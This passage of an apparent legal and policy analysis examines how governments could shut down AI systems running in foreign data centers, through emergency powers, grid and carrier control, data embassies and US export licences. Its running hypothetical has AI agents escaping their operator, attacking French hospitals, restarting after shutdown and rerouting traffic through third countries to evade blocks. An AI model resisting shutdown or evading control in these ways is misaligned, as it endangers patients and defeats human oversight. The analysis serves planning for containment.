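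Article 35 is broader and lets a member suspend the international telecommunication service altogether, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The member need not give a reason, but it must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users, particularly for damages, so a customer who loses a connection would have to seek compensation under national law or a contract.

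With these powers, France could order its carriers to drop all traffic from a cluster in the Gulf, or to close every route to the host country where the cables come ashore. A country that the cables pass through could also stop the traffic. Neither article permits France to cut a cable in the host's waters or break into the host's routers. A rogue AI could easily get around the block by sending its traffic through a rented server in a third country. Isolating the cluster completely would require action by the host's carriers, or cooperation from the satellite companies and every state with a direct link to the host.

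### One system and three hosts

Suppose a company rents 2,000 chips in a Gulf data center from an American cloud company. The AI agents it runs there escape its control and start breaking into French hospital networks. French investigators trace the attacks to those chips, send the host government the evidence, and ask it to stop the agents.

If the host state consents to the shutdown, it can order the cloud company to end the program, and its own technicians can cut the power if the agents restart themselves. France may help as far as the host allows. Permission to stop the program would not cover copying the customer's files, so France would have to ask for that separately. The customer might later claim compensation from the host under an investment treaty, but such a claim would not make the shutdown wrongful towards France or the host.

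If the ministry instead acknowledges the message and promises to investigate, it has probably broken no rule for the first hours, and perhaps for days, since it may reasonably want to check the evidence before cutting off a paying customer. In the meantime, France can block traffic at its own end, ask the cloud company to act under its terms of service and ask Washington to order the company to do so, all without the host's permission. If these measures fail and patients begin to die, a French agency could try to disable the program remotely and plead necessity. France would need that plea more than Britain would, because it has publicly said that another state's cyber operation breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory. It could hardly argue that its own operation, with effects in the Gulf, did not breach the host's sovereignty.

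If the host flatly refuses, it breaches its duty, at least for governments that accept that the duty applies in cyberspace. France could then take countermeasures, including sending a remote command to pause the agents. Washington could still order the cloud company to send that command, which would be quicker and legally safer than a French intrusion. If the host blocked both attempts, only cutting the power would work. France has no right to do that without the host's consent or the Security Council's authorization, unless the deaths in its hospitals amounted to an armed attack and France relied on the contested doctrine. International law is therefore more permissive about remote methods than physical ones, although a hostile host is well placed to defeat remote methods.

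### Threatening sabotage in advance

In the French case the harm has already begun, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states act earlier, by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and physically attack data centers only as a last resort. The aim is to prevent both domination by one country and the loss of control over a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every intellectual task.

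In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the first round of critics. They say that a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI with full autonomy would warrant disruption. Even allies would have good reason for alarm, they argue, since they too would suffer if the developer lost control. RAND researchers had called the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply with the legal claim that sabotage is self-defence against the aggression of a bid for dominance. They compare it to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme and expect norms to become more accepting as governments grasp the danger.

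Current law gives a state little basis for threatening or using force against a data center in another state to stop the development of powerful AI. The UN Charter bans threats as well as force, and the ICJ said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Building a powerful AI is not an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack begins generally require the attack to be imminent. The American strikes on Iran are a disputed precedent. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that they met neither the self-defence nor the Security Council exception, though it is a critic's work and Washington would contest it. Changing the norm would take the practice and agreement of many states, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression one of the few rules that no ordinary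 treaty can override. That would also be an obstacle for *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which invokes Article 51 of the Charter to authorise "protective actions" against superintelligence projects anywhere on earth. A state that had not joined the treaty would keep its Charter protection against force.

Less severe operations are easier to defend legally. The Lieber Institute chapter concludes that some cyber operations could impede China's AI development without amounting to force, and that some, depending on the method, would not be prohibited intervention either. One example is corrupting a system's training data. Such operations may still breach the sovereignty rule for states that accept it. A project in the Gulf raises a further problem because the rival developer may be American or Chinese while the damage occurs in the UAE, which has attacked nobody.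 A self-defence argument against the developer's government does not automatically extend to the host state.

Strategists have raised different objections. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a government, since it would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend money on protection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses how hard it is to see a rival's progress. A state could therefore attack too early or miss its chance to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can withstand cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile threats remain, and the arrangement becomes dangerously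 unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, but Emirati officials have since considered doing so with parts of the Abu Dhabi campus.

Two alternatives from RAND researchers rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient so that attackers gain less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Neither approach would stop a system already out of control, nor would threats of sabotage, because such threats only influence governments. In that emergency, the most useful part of the MAIM proposal is its suggestion of joint off-switches, which would amount to consent in advance. But if only Washington and Beijing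 agreed to an off-switch for a data center in Abu Dhabi, they would still lack the UAE's consent.

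## What host governments can order under their own law

A host government that agrees to a shutdown still needs authority under its own law, because company employees operate the breakers and network switches. Malaysia's published statutes give its officials most of the powers they would need. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, outsiders have to infer some of the powers from licensing rules, state ownership and how regulators have acted in the past.

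All three governments regulate the companies that supply data centers with power and network connections. The governments or their investment funds also own large stakes in those companies.

| | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | Saudi Arabia | Peninsular Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity regulator | Department of Energy | Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority, alongside the Ministry of Energy | Energy Commission, alongside the energy ministry |
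| High-voltage grid company | TAQA's transmission arm | National Grid, a subsidiary of the Saudi Electricity Company | Tenaga Nasional |
| State stake in the grid company | The Abu Dhabi government has a majority | The Public Investment Fund has a majority | State-linked funds have large holdings |
| Telecommunications regulator | Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) | Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) |
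| Main carriers | e& and du; the federal government's investment authority is the largest shareholder in both | stc, in which the Public Investment Fund has a majority, and smaller rivals | Telekom Malaysia, in which state-linked funds have large holdings, and private rivals |

The Malaysian column leaves out the two states on Borneo, which regulate their own electricity. Sabah's current law, the Energy Commission of Sabah's *Electricity Supply Enactment* (2023), took effect in January 2024.

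### Malaysia's powers over networks

Malaysia's broadest power is in section 266 of its *Communications and Multimedia Act 1998*. It applies in a public emergency or "in the interest of public safety", so the government does not have to proclaim a state of emergency first. The king, or a minister he has authorised, may suspend a company's licence or take temporary control of its network or service. They may also withdraw a service from a particular person, block communications on a specified subject, and take possession of customer equipment.

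These powers could reach almost every part of a data center except its electricity supply. Carriers hold licences under the Act, and cloud companies with a presence in Malaysia have needed a licence since 2022. A cloud platform probably counts as an "applications service", which the Act defines as a service that runs over a network. If so, the minister could take control of it and have the company's staff send the stop command. Tenant-owned servers are harder to classify. They may be customer equipment, but the drafters in 1998 were probably thinking of telephones and modems.

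The Act also applies to licensees outside Malaysia, so the minister could send an order to engineers in Seattle, though Malaysian police could not go there to enforce it. If the government wanted a system to keep running, it could also use its power to take control of the service and forbid staff in Malaysia to carry out a stop order from Washington.

A company would have little chance of overturning the order in court, because a certificate signed by the king is conclusive proof that an emergency exists or that the order serves public safety. A judge might still ask whether the king had authorised the minister. If the minister takes possession of a licensed company's facilities, the company is entitled to "adequate compensation", which the minister sets after hearing from the company. The section provides no compensation for the company's customers, or for a licensed company whose service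 the minister only suspends.

The penalty for resisting is small for a company. Before amendments took effect in February 2025, obstructing an authorised officer carried a fine of up to 20,000 ringgit (roughly $5,000) or six months in prison, according to The Star's *Amendments to Communications And Multimedia Act 1998 come into force today* (2025). The fine may be higher now. A cloud company would worry more about its licence than the fine, while an engineer on the site would worry more about prison.

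Officials who want to stop a single program have a less drastic option. Under section 263, a licensee must help, as far as reasonably necessary, to prevent an offence or preserve national security if the MCMC or another authority asks in writing. The national security ground is useful against a rogue AI because most computer crimes require a person with intent, and there may be no such person. This problem also affects permanent confiscation, because if someone contests the forfeiture of seized equipment, the authorities must prove an offence or a breach of licence, though they don't need to convict anyone.

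Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also lets the head of the National Cyber Security Agency direct owners of critical infrastructure to take particular measures after a cyber incident. An owner who refuses risks a fine of up to 200,000 ringgit or three years in prison. The power applies only to owners the government has already designated, so it may not extend to every commercial data center.

### Malaysia's powers over electricity and fuel

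Malaysia's *Petroleum and Electricity (Control of Supplies) Act 1974*, which dates from the 1973–74 oil crisis, allows a minister chosen by the prime minister to make "any regulations whatsoever" that he considers desirable for restricting the supply and use of electricity. He may ban its use for specified purposes and authorise the utility to cut off any customer it believes is breaking the ban, whatever the supply contract says. Nobody may sue the utility or its employees for doing so. Breaking the regulations can carry a fine of up to 10,000 ringgit or two years in prison.

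The Act also covers diesel, the usual fuel for backup generators. The minister may restrict the sale, transport and storage of petroleum products. If he banned the storage of diesel at the site, the police could seize the fuel in the tanks. A senior enough police officer who reasonably believes that someone is breaking the regulations may enter the premises to inspect them and collect evidence, but the Act does not expressly allow the officer to switch off a running generator.

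The data center's lawyers could argue that its routers are exempt, even if its AI chips are not, because the Act's definition of electricity excludes power used for "the transmission of any communication or signal". They could also argue that a regulation aimed at one building abuses a power that Parliament granted for rationing. Parliament can annul the regulations if both houses agree, but what the utility had already done would remain lawful.

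A more basic problem is that the Act expires after a year unless the king extends it, for up to a year at a time, by a notice in the official gazette. Officials would have to check that an extension was in force before relying on the Act. If the Act had lapsed, the government might have to use the licensing powers in its ordinary electricity law or proclaim an emergency.

Suppose the AI agents attacking French hospitals were running in Johor, the state next to Singapore where many of Malaysia's new data centers stand, and the Malaysian cabinet agreed to stop them. The communications minister would use section 266 to order the cloud company to end the customer's program, and the MCMC would tell the carriers to cut its connections. If the agents restarted themselves, the minister responsible for the 1974 Act would publish a regulation banning the use of electricity for that computation. Tenaga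 Nasional would decide that the site was breaking the ban, and its control-room engineers would open the breakers at the substation. Police would go to the site to deal with the fuel. The network order could probably go out within hours, but the electricity order would have to wait for lawyers to draft the regulation.

A proclamation of emergency would remove most of the legal doubts. Article 150 of Malaysia's constitution allows the king, normally on the cabinet's advice, to proclaim one when a grave emergency threatens security, economic life or public order. The article also bars the courts from reviewing his decision. During the Covid-19 emergency declared in January 2021, the government issued an ordinance that let officials take temporary possession of land, buildings and movable property. Anyone who refused risked a fine of up to 5 million ringgit or ten years in prison. A similar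 ordinance could cover a whole data center, including the generators and the chips.

### The UAE's divided responsibilities

In the UAE, orders to cut a data center's power and its network connection would come from different governments. Abu Dhabi runs its own electricity sector, while the federal government regulates telecommunications.

Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy licenses the companies that generate, transmit and supply power in the emirate. It can presumably have a customer disconnected in an emergency, though this is inferred from its licensing role. The government could also use its majority stake in the utility TAQA to do so. For Stargate UAE, the department would call TAQA's transmission arm, whose engineers would open the breakers on the lines into the campus. Because the state controls the utility, its managers would probably comply without first asking which statute authorized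 the order.

Someone would still have to shut down the on-site generators. Khazna's technicians could do it if told to by Khazna's parent company, G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If they refused, the government could send the police or the fire service. The fire service cut the power at an Amazon data center in the UAE after an Iranian strike in March 2026.

The TDRA would give the network order to e& and du. Its predecessor threatened to use such a power against a foreign company's service in 2010, when it announced that both carriers would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October because the Canadian company's encrypted system put users beyond the reach of Emirati law. It withdrew the threat three days before the deadline, saying that the services now complied. The carriers showed no sign of resisting, and the regulator did not need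 a declaration of emergency. The case is only indirect evidence that a network order could shut down a data center, because BlackBerry's services depended on Emirati mobile networks and a data center might also have private fibre or satellite links.

The UAE constitution provides for martial law. The president proposes it with the cabinet's consent, and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, has to approve the decree. The government could probably stop a single computation without going through this procedure.

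Seizing the chips would be a separate step. Emirati prosecutors can authorise searches and seizures without a judge's approval, but only when investigating a suspected crime. A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could expect to lose its licence, and its staff could face prosecution for obstructing officials. The company could challenge the order in court afterwards, but Emirati courts do not review what they regard as acts of sovereignty, and the government would probably classify a national-security order as one.

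Registering a company in a financial free zone changes little of this. The Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) have their own commercial laws and English-language courts that apply common law. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) describes them as popular places for holding companies that own data centers. The data centers are usually outside the zones. Federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, because a 2004 federal law exempts them only from federal civil and commercial law. An investor could ask an ADGM court for damages if a shutdown broke a contract, but the court does not control whether TAQA supplies power to the data center.

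### Saudi Arabia's royal power

The Saudi king has the broadest emergency power of any official in the three countries. Article 62 of the Basic Law of Governance, which serves as the kingdom's constitution, allows him to take urgent measures without first asking a court or legislature when an imminent danger threatens the kingdom's territory, its people's security and interests, or the work of its institutions. The article does not mention data centers, so his power to shut one down under it is inferred from its broad wording.

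Ordinary regulation might be enough. Hajjaji notes that data center operators must register with the CST, which also regulates the carriers, so one agency could give orders to both the site and the companies that connect it. Under the kingdom's 2022 telecommunications law, the CST can suspend a service or licence, and fines can reach 25 million riyals (about $6.7 million). The CST's predecessor set a precedent in August 2010, when it ordered Saudi carriers to stop BlackBerry's messenger service. It let the service continue a few days later while the companies worked on meeting its demands.

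At a data center that Humain operates, the government could give the same order in its role as an owner. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund, which controls Humain, the Saudi Electricity Company and stc. If he decided on a shutdown, Humain's managers could stop the program while the Ministry of Energy told National Grid to open the breakers at the substation. This route is also an inference, based on who owns and regulates the companies, because the kingdom has not published a procedure for such a case.

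An American operator would be outside that chain of ownership but would depend on the same grid and carriers. It might also have a Saudi state investor as a partner, and Hajjaji warns that such investors may have consent rights over key operational decisions. If the contract treated stopping the cluster as a key decision, the investor could delay a shutdown that the operator wanted.

A company could later ask the Board of Grievances, Saudi Arabia's administrative court system, to annul a regulator's decision. The Board cannot hear cases about sovereign acts, so it almost certainly could not review an order from the king. The country's special economic zone for cloud computing gives companies little protection, because the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud companies there too.

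### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A host government can promise in advance not to use some of these powers. The best-known example is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which holds copies of Estonia's population register, land register and other essential databases. The two prime ministers signed the terms in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published them as the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017).

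Article 3 makes the rooms that hold Estonia's servers inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition and seizure. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval "in case of fire or other emergencies" that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no such exception for embassies. Article 3 is closer to the rule for consulates, which lets a host assume consent in a fire or similar disaster.

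A rogue AI on the servers could count as an emergency if it was endangering people, which would allow Luxembourg's officials to go in and switch the machines off. They would have a weaker case for taking the disks away, because the equipment is immune from "every form of legal process" and the data have the status of Estonian state archives. It is also unclear whether they could presume Estonia's approval if Estonia had expressly refused it.

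Luxembourg's authorities might not have to enter Estonia's rooms in the data center to shut down its systems. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for innovation in government, the Luxembourg government owns the data center, so it controls the power supply outside those rooms. Cutting the power would normally breach its agreement with Estonia, which requires Luxembourg to provide the rooms in full working condition. Cutting the network would breach a separate promise not to restrict the site's communications in any way, which has no exception for emergencies. Luxembourg could argue that Estonia had used the rooms for a purpose the agreement does not allow, or it could plead necessity under general international law.

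Terminating the agreement would take too long to help. Either government must give 24 months' notice, and even then Luxembourg has to protect the equipment until an Estonian representative collects it. Disputes that the governments cannot settle go to three arbitrators, and each government has two months to appoint its own.

The agreement gives Estonia no police power in Luxembourg. No clause allows Estonian officers to search the building or arrest a technician who refuses instructions. According to the explanatory note, individuals receive no privileges or immunities, so Luxembourg's police can still arrest an Estonian engineer working there. Estonia can shut the servers down because it owns and runs them.

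### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar for AI. On 14 April 2025, the CST opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create data embassies for foreign entities under foreign law (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft has three models.

A foreign government would run a Private Hub, which would have sovereign immunity, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025). EnterpriseAM adds that the hub could be a whole data center or an isolated part of one, and would host only that government's data and services. The government would manage it under its own law, on terms agreed with Saudi Arabia. An Extended Hub would also depend on an agreement between the two states, but a company would operate it and could serve customers there. In a Virtual Hub, a service provider in Saudi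 Arabia would run the computers, and foreign law would apply to the customers' content.

Saudi Arabia could terminate an arrangement to protect its national interests or because of diplomatic problems, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. But the privileges would continue after termination in a Private or Extended Hub for whatever period the two states had agreed, and in a Virtual Hub for a transitional period of, for example, 120 days. Termination would therefore not give Saudi officials immediate access if a system went out of control. A right of emergency entry like Luxembourg's would presumably have to come from the agreement with each foreign state.

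National Grid and the carriers would still control the power and network connections outside the hub. How the draft affected their power to cut those connections would depend on what the kingdom had promised. Cutting the network connection would breach an agreement that copied Luxembourg's ban on restricting communications, but if the agreement protected only the rooms and the data, the kingdom could still disconnect them.

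The draft does not appear to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, omits it from a list of recent technology policies. Unless it has been enacted since, a foreign company's data center in the kingdom remains under ordinary Saudi law.

### Bahrain's cloud law and the UAE's plans

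Bahrain's Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 already lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers remain under the law of the customer's home country. The decree protects the data but does not make the building inviolable or exempt the operator from Bahrain's electricity and telecommunications rules. Bahraini firefighters and police could presumably still enter in an emergency, and the utility could still cut the power. Because the decree is domestic law, Bahrain could repeal it without the notice that Luxembourg owes Estonia, unless it had promised a particular country otherwise.

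The UAE's plans are less definite. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* mentions Emirati proposals for "digital embassies," which would let foreign governments and firms keep control of data and systems under their own national laws. In January 2026, India and the UAE agreed to explore the idea. The rules on emergency entry, supply cuts and notice would depend on the terms of each agreement. For now, these plans don't seem to limit what Emirati authorities could order at Stargate UAE.

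### Whether a data embassy moves control abroad

Supporters of data embassies say they offer more than protection from the host's officials. After Saudi Arabia and the United States announced AI agreements in May 2025, Bloomberg suggested, according to EnterpriseAM, that the draft law could give the United States control over computing power in the kingdom and help keep that computing power from China. Computer Weekly cited analysts who expected the law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips.

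The claim is most plausible for a Private Hub. If the US government ran one, its own staff would hold the control plane and could stop any program without asking Saudi Arabia. But the hub could host only the US government's own data and services, so it would not cover the chips Humain buys to serve its customers.

In an Extended Hub with an American operator, the U.S. government could order the company to stop a program, which it can already do without a data embassy. The agreement might help by making a conflicting Saudi order less likely, so that the company's engineers would not have to choose which government to disobey. In a Virtual Hub run by Humain, a Saudi company, American law might govern a customer's files, but Humain would still send the stop command. If Humain refused, the United States would need Saudi courts or police to make it comply.

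Data embassies could make a shutdown harder. Suppose a foreign government lost control of an AI system running in a Private Hub and denied there was a problem. Saudi technicians would be the only people close enough to reach the machines, but sovereign immunity would bar them from entering. The kingdom could still cut grid power by opening the breakers at the substation, but it could not legally shut off the hub's generators if the agreement included them in the protected site. If the agreement protected only the server halls, as Luxembourg did with Estonia's rooms, the host could cut all the power from outside.

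A host could expressly agree to let a foreign state enforce that state's law at the site. American border officers have inspected passengers bound for the United States at Abu Dhabi's airport since 2014, under an agreement with the UAE. A data center agreement could similarly allow foreign inspectors to be stationed at the site and to order a shutdown. The host would have to specify what the inspectors could do if the staff refused, and whether its police would help them.

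## What bilateral agreements and export licences say about control

No published US agreement with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia appears to give American inspectors, an operator or a joint body the power to order a shutdown. Many of the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot rule out such a clause. The known terms mostly concern who may buy American chips, what the buyers must report and which customers they must turn away.

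### The UAE framework and the Microsoft deal

The US and UAE governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. In the four-paragraph official statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States agreed to facilitate the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". The statement does not specify these standards. The governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress. The group could agree on an emergency procedure, but the statement gives it no authority over the data center.

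A month later, American officials had still not decided on the security conditions for exporting the chips or on how to enforce the deal, according to sources in a Reuters report that The New Arab published as *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. Two of the sources expected the conditions to ban Chinese technology and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals at the site. The Trump administration had also said that American companies would operate the data centers. That promise matters more than either restriction to who could shut the site down, because American companies would run the control plane. No detailed conditions for the campus appear to have become public since.

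Microsoft and G42 gave an earlier set of assurances to the US and UAE governments when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The companies described the assurances as a binding agreement but have not published the text. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which draws on a research trip to the UAE in late 2024, repeats press reports that the agreement bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. G42 also gave the CSIS researchers documents listing its obligations under US export licences, which were to accept inspections, keep records, monitor computer security and notify the American government of any noncompliance.

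All of these obligations concern use and disclosure. In the data centers it runs itself, Microsoft can stop a program regardless of the assurances, because it has the control plane. According to CSIS, G42 and Khazna were building three of these data centers for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. If G42 broke the surveillance ban on machines it ran itself, Microsoft could withdraw its services and pursue whatever remedies the contract provides, but the chips in G42's racks would keep working.

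### What a breach of a licence allows

An American company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. The application names the product, the quantity, the final recipient and the intended use. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as reporting requirements or limits on who can use the chips. The exporter has to tell the foreign recipient which conditions apply to it. US law generally keeps licences confidential, so the public usually learns of a condition only if an official or a company mentions it.

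If Humain, for instance, had to report its large customers and concealed one, BIS could suspend or revoke the licence and stop further shipments, but it could not switch off the chips already in Riyadh. It could also put Humain on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. Suppliers might then have to withhold spare parts and software updates. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison if American authorities can arrest them.

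Another provision, General Prohibition Ten, comes closer to a shutdown order. It forbids anyone to use or service an item they know was exported or transferred in violation of the export rules. If BIS informed Humain that a shipment of chips had violated the rules, Humain would commit a further violation by running the chips. A company that depends on American supplies might well turn them off.

A company with its government's support might not comply with US export controls. In March 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a list of about 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of new controls, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them could also be breaking the law. Foreign airports had reason to turn the planes away, but Russian airlines kept flying many of them within Russia. A host government that wanted a cluster to keep running could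 protect its operator in the same way.

BIS could write a shutdown procedure into a future licence. It might require the operator to give the US government a contact on duty at all hours, and to stop a customer's program within an hour of receiving credible evidence of danger. No publicly known licence contains such a condition. An operator that ignored the procedure would face the same penalties as one that failed to file a report, but a willing operator would at least have decided in advance who could give the order.

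### The November 2025 approvals

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy advanced Nvidia chips. EnterpriseAM reports that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, while Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions 35,000 processors for the two companies, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country.

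The power figures fit 35,000 chips per company better than 17,500. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips need nearly 70 megawatts before cooling. That would suit a 100-megawatt data center, while 17,500 chips would use only about half its capacity. Either number was well below what the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

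The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security, but the details do not seem to be public. The requirements may have had limited use in G42's case, since only a first batch of chips had reached the company before the rules changed in July 2026. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in the same month as the approvals. American officials said it would give the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. The full text does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it covers emergencies. Governments often use memorandums for commitments they do not intend to be legally binding.

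Saudi Arabia still depends on individual licences. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke a Saudi licence for a particular product or user. Because Humain plans to run many of its own machines, the United States can influence how it uses them mainly through licence conditions. That influence is greatest while Humain is waiting for a delivery and weakens once it has the chips it needs.

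### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS no longer requires individual licences for part of the UAE's AI industry. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exports need a licence. The rule moved the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies.

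Membership of that group would normally have ended enforcement of the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

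Any other company in the UAE needs a licence, but it can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request. BIS also intends to look favorably on licence applications that involve MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

Since OpenAI and Oracle are both on the list, new chips for their machines at Stargate UAE can enter the country without a licence. BIS therefore cannot use licence conditions to require an emergency contact or a shutdown procedure. The companies could still promise these things in a contract or in a separate agreement with the US government.

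The end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the export regulations still apply to companies on the list. They require a licence, whatever the destination, when an exporter knows that a product is for a prohibited use or recipient. They cover work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some military and intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List. The July rule relaxed some of the missile controls for the UAE and left the others in place.

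None of these controls mentions an AI system that has escaped its operator. If the agents attacking French hospitals were running on G42's chips for an Emirati customer, G42 might not have violated any export rule. BIS would then have no violation to punish, though it could remove G42 from the list, which would affect G42's next delivery.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The eight American companies and the government agencies have no such deadline. If the approval lapses, G42 will need licences for new chips, and BIS will be able to attach conditions to those licences again. G42 could presumably keep running the chips it already has, because the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers.

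### What a "U.S. company" might be

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it did not define "U.S. companies". The explanation implies that a company that met this condition would not need to apply. But the binding note in the regulation makes no such exception, so G42 would be wise to get a notice from BIS even if it became a U.S. company.

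BIS had clearer terms available. Elsewhere in the rule it refers to "U.S.-headquartered" companies, and the export regulations define a "U.S. person" to include any company organised under American law. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the phrase to mean U.S.-headquartered, but nothing in the rule confirms this. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could satisfy it.

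BIS has not explained the omission, and the Commerce Department did not answer EnterpriseAM's request for comment. Washington may have wanted to be able to back out if it became worried about technology reaching China. A vague, temporary approval also gives it something to trade for Emirati investment. Or the administration may want an American stake in G42, since it has already taken one in the chip maker Intel.

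The possible conversions would give American authorities very different amounts of control:

| What G42 might do | What American authorities would gain | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Create a parent company in an American state | A parent that a US court could order to instruct its subsidiaries | Authority over Emirati owners and staff at the site |
| Sell a majority of its shares to American investors | Owners under US jurisdiction who could replace the board | Direct jurisdiction over G42 itself, if it remained an Emirati company |
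| Move its headquarters to the United States | Executives, and perhaps engineers with credentials, within reach of US courts | Physical access to the machines |
| Put sensitive operations under a separate American board | Authority over those operations | Authority over the rest of the group |

Moving the engineers who can shut down the data center would probably help more in an emergency than changing the company's registration. A Delaware court's order to a new parent company would achieve little if everyone who could send the stop command was in Abu Dhabi and the UAE government told them not to send it.

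Converting G42 into an American company might also give the United States a claim over the power and cooling at Stargate UAE. If Khazna stayed in the group, a US court could order G42 to have the site's generators or cooling shut down. But Khazna's technicians would still be subject to the Emirati police. The owners could also leave Khazna out of the conversion, because BIS named only G42 and Core42.

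American ownership of G42 might drive away the customers that Washington most wants to keep within its jurisdiction. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and sensitive industries, promising that they will keep legal and political control over their computing. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would fatally undermine that offer, whose selling point is freedom from US law. American police with a warrant can already demand data that an American company holds abroad. Customers who objected could move to an operator with no American parent, and an order to G42 would no longer affect their programs.

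G42 does not seem to have become majority American-owned. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. Just Security cites reports of an Emirati promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned, while Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

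### Whether Washington gave up oversight

BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also argued that the UAE has an effective system for controlling sensitive exports, and that an American export control officer stationed there works with local authorities to prevent diversion. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42 expects the change to improve security.

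Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over computing power and got little in return. G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments, and the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments. With fewer licences, the US government has less visibility and legal authority. The article warns that Chinese companies could use Emirati data centers remotely, because the limits on such use were in licences that no longer apply.

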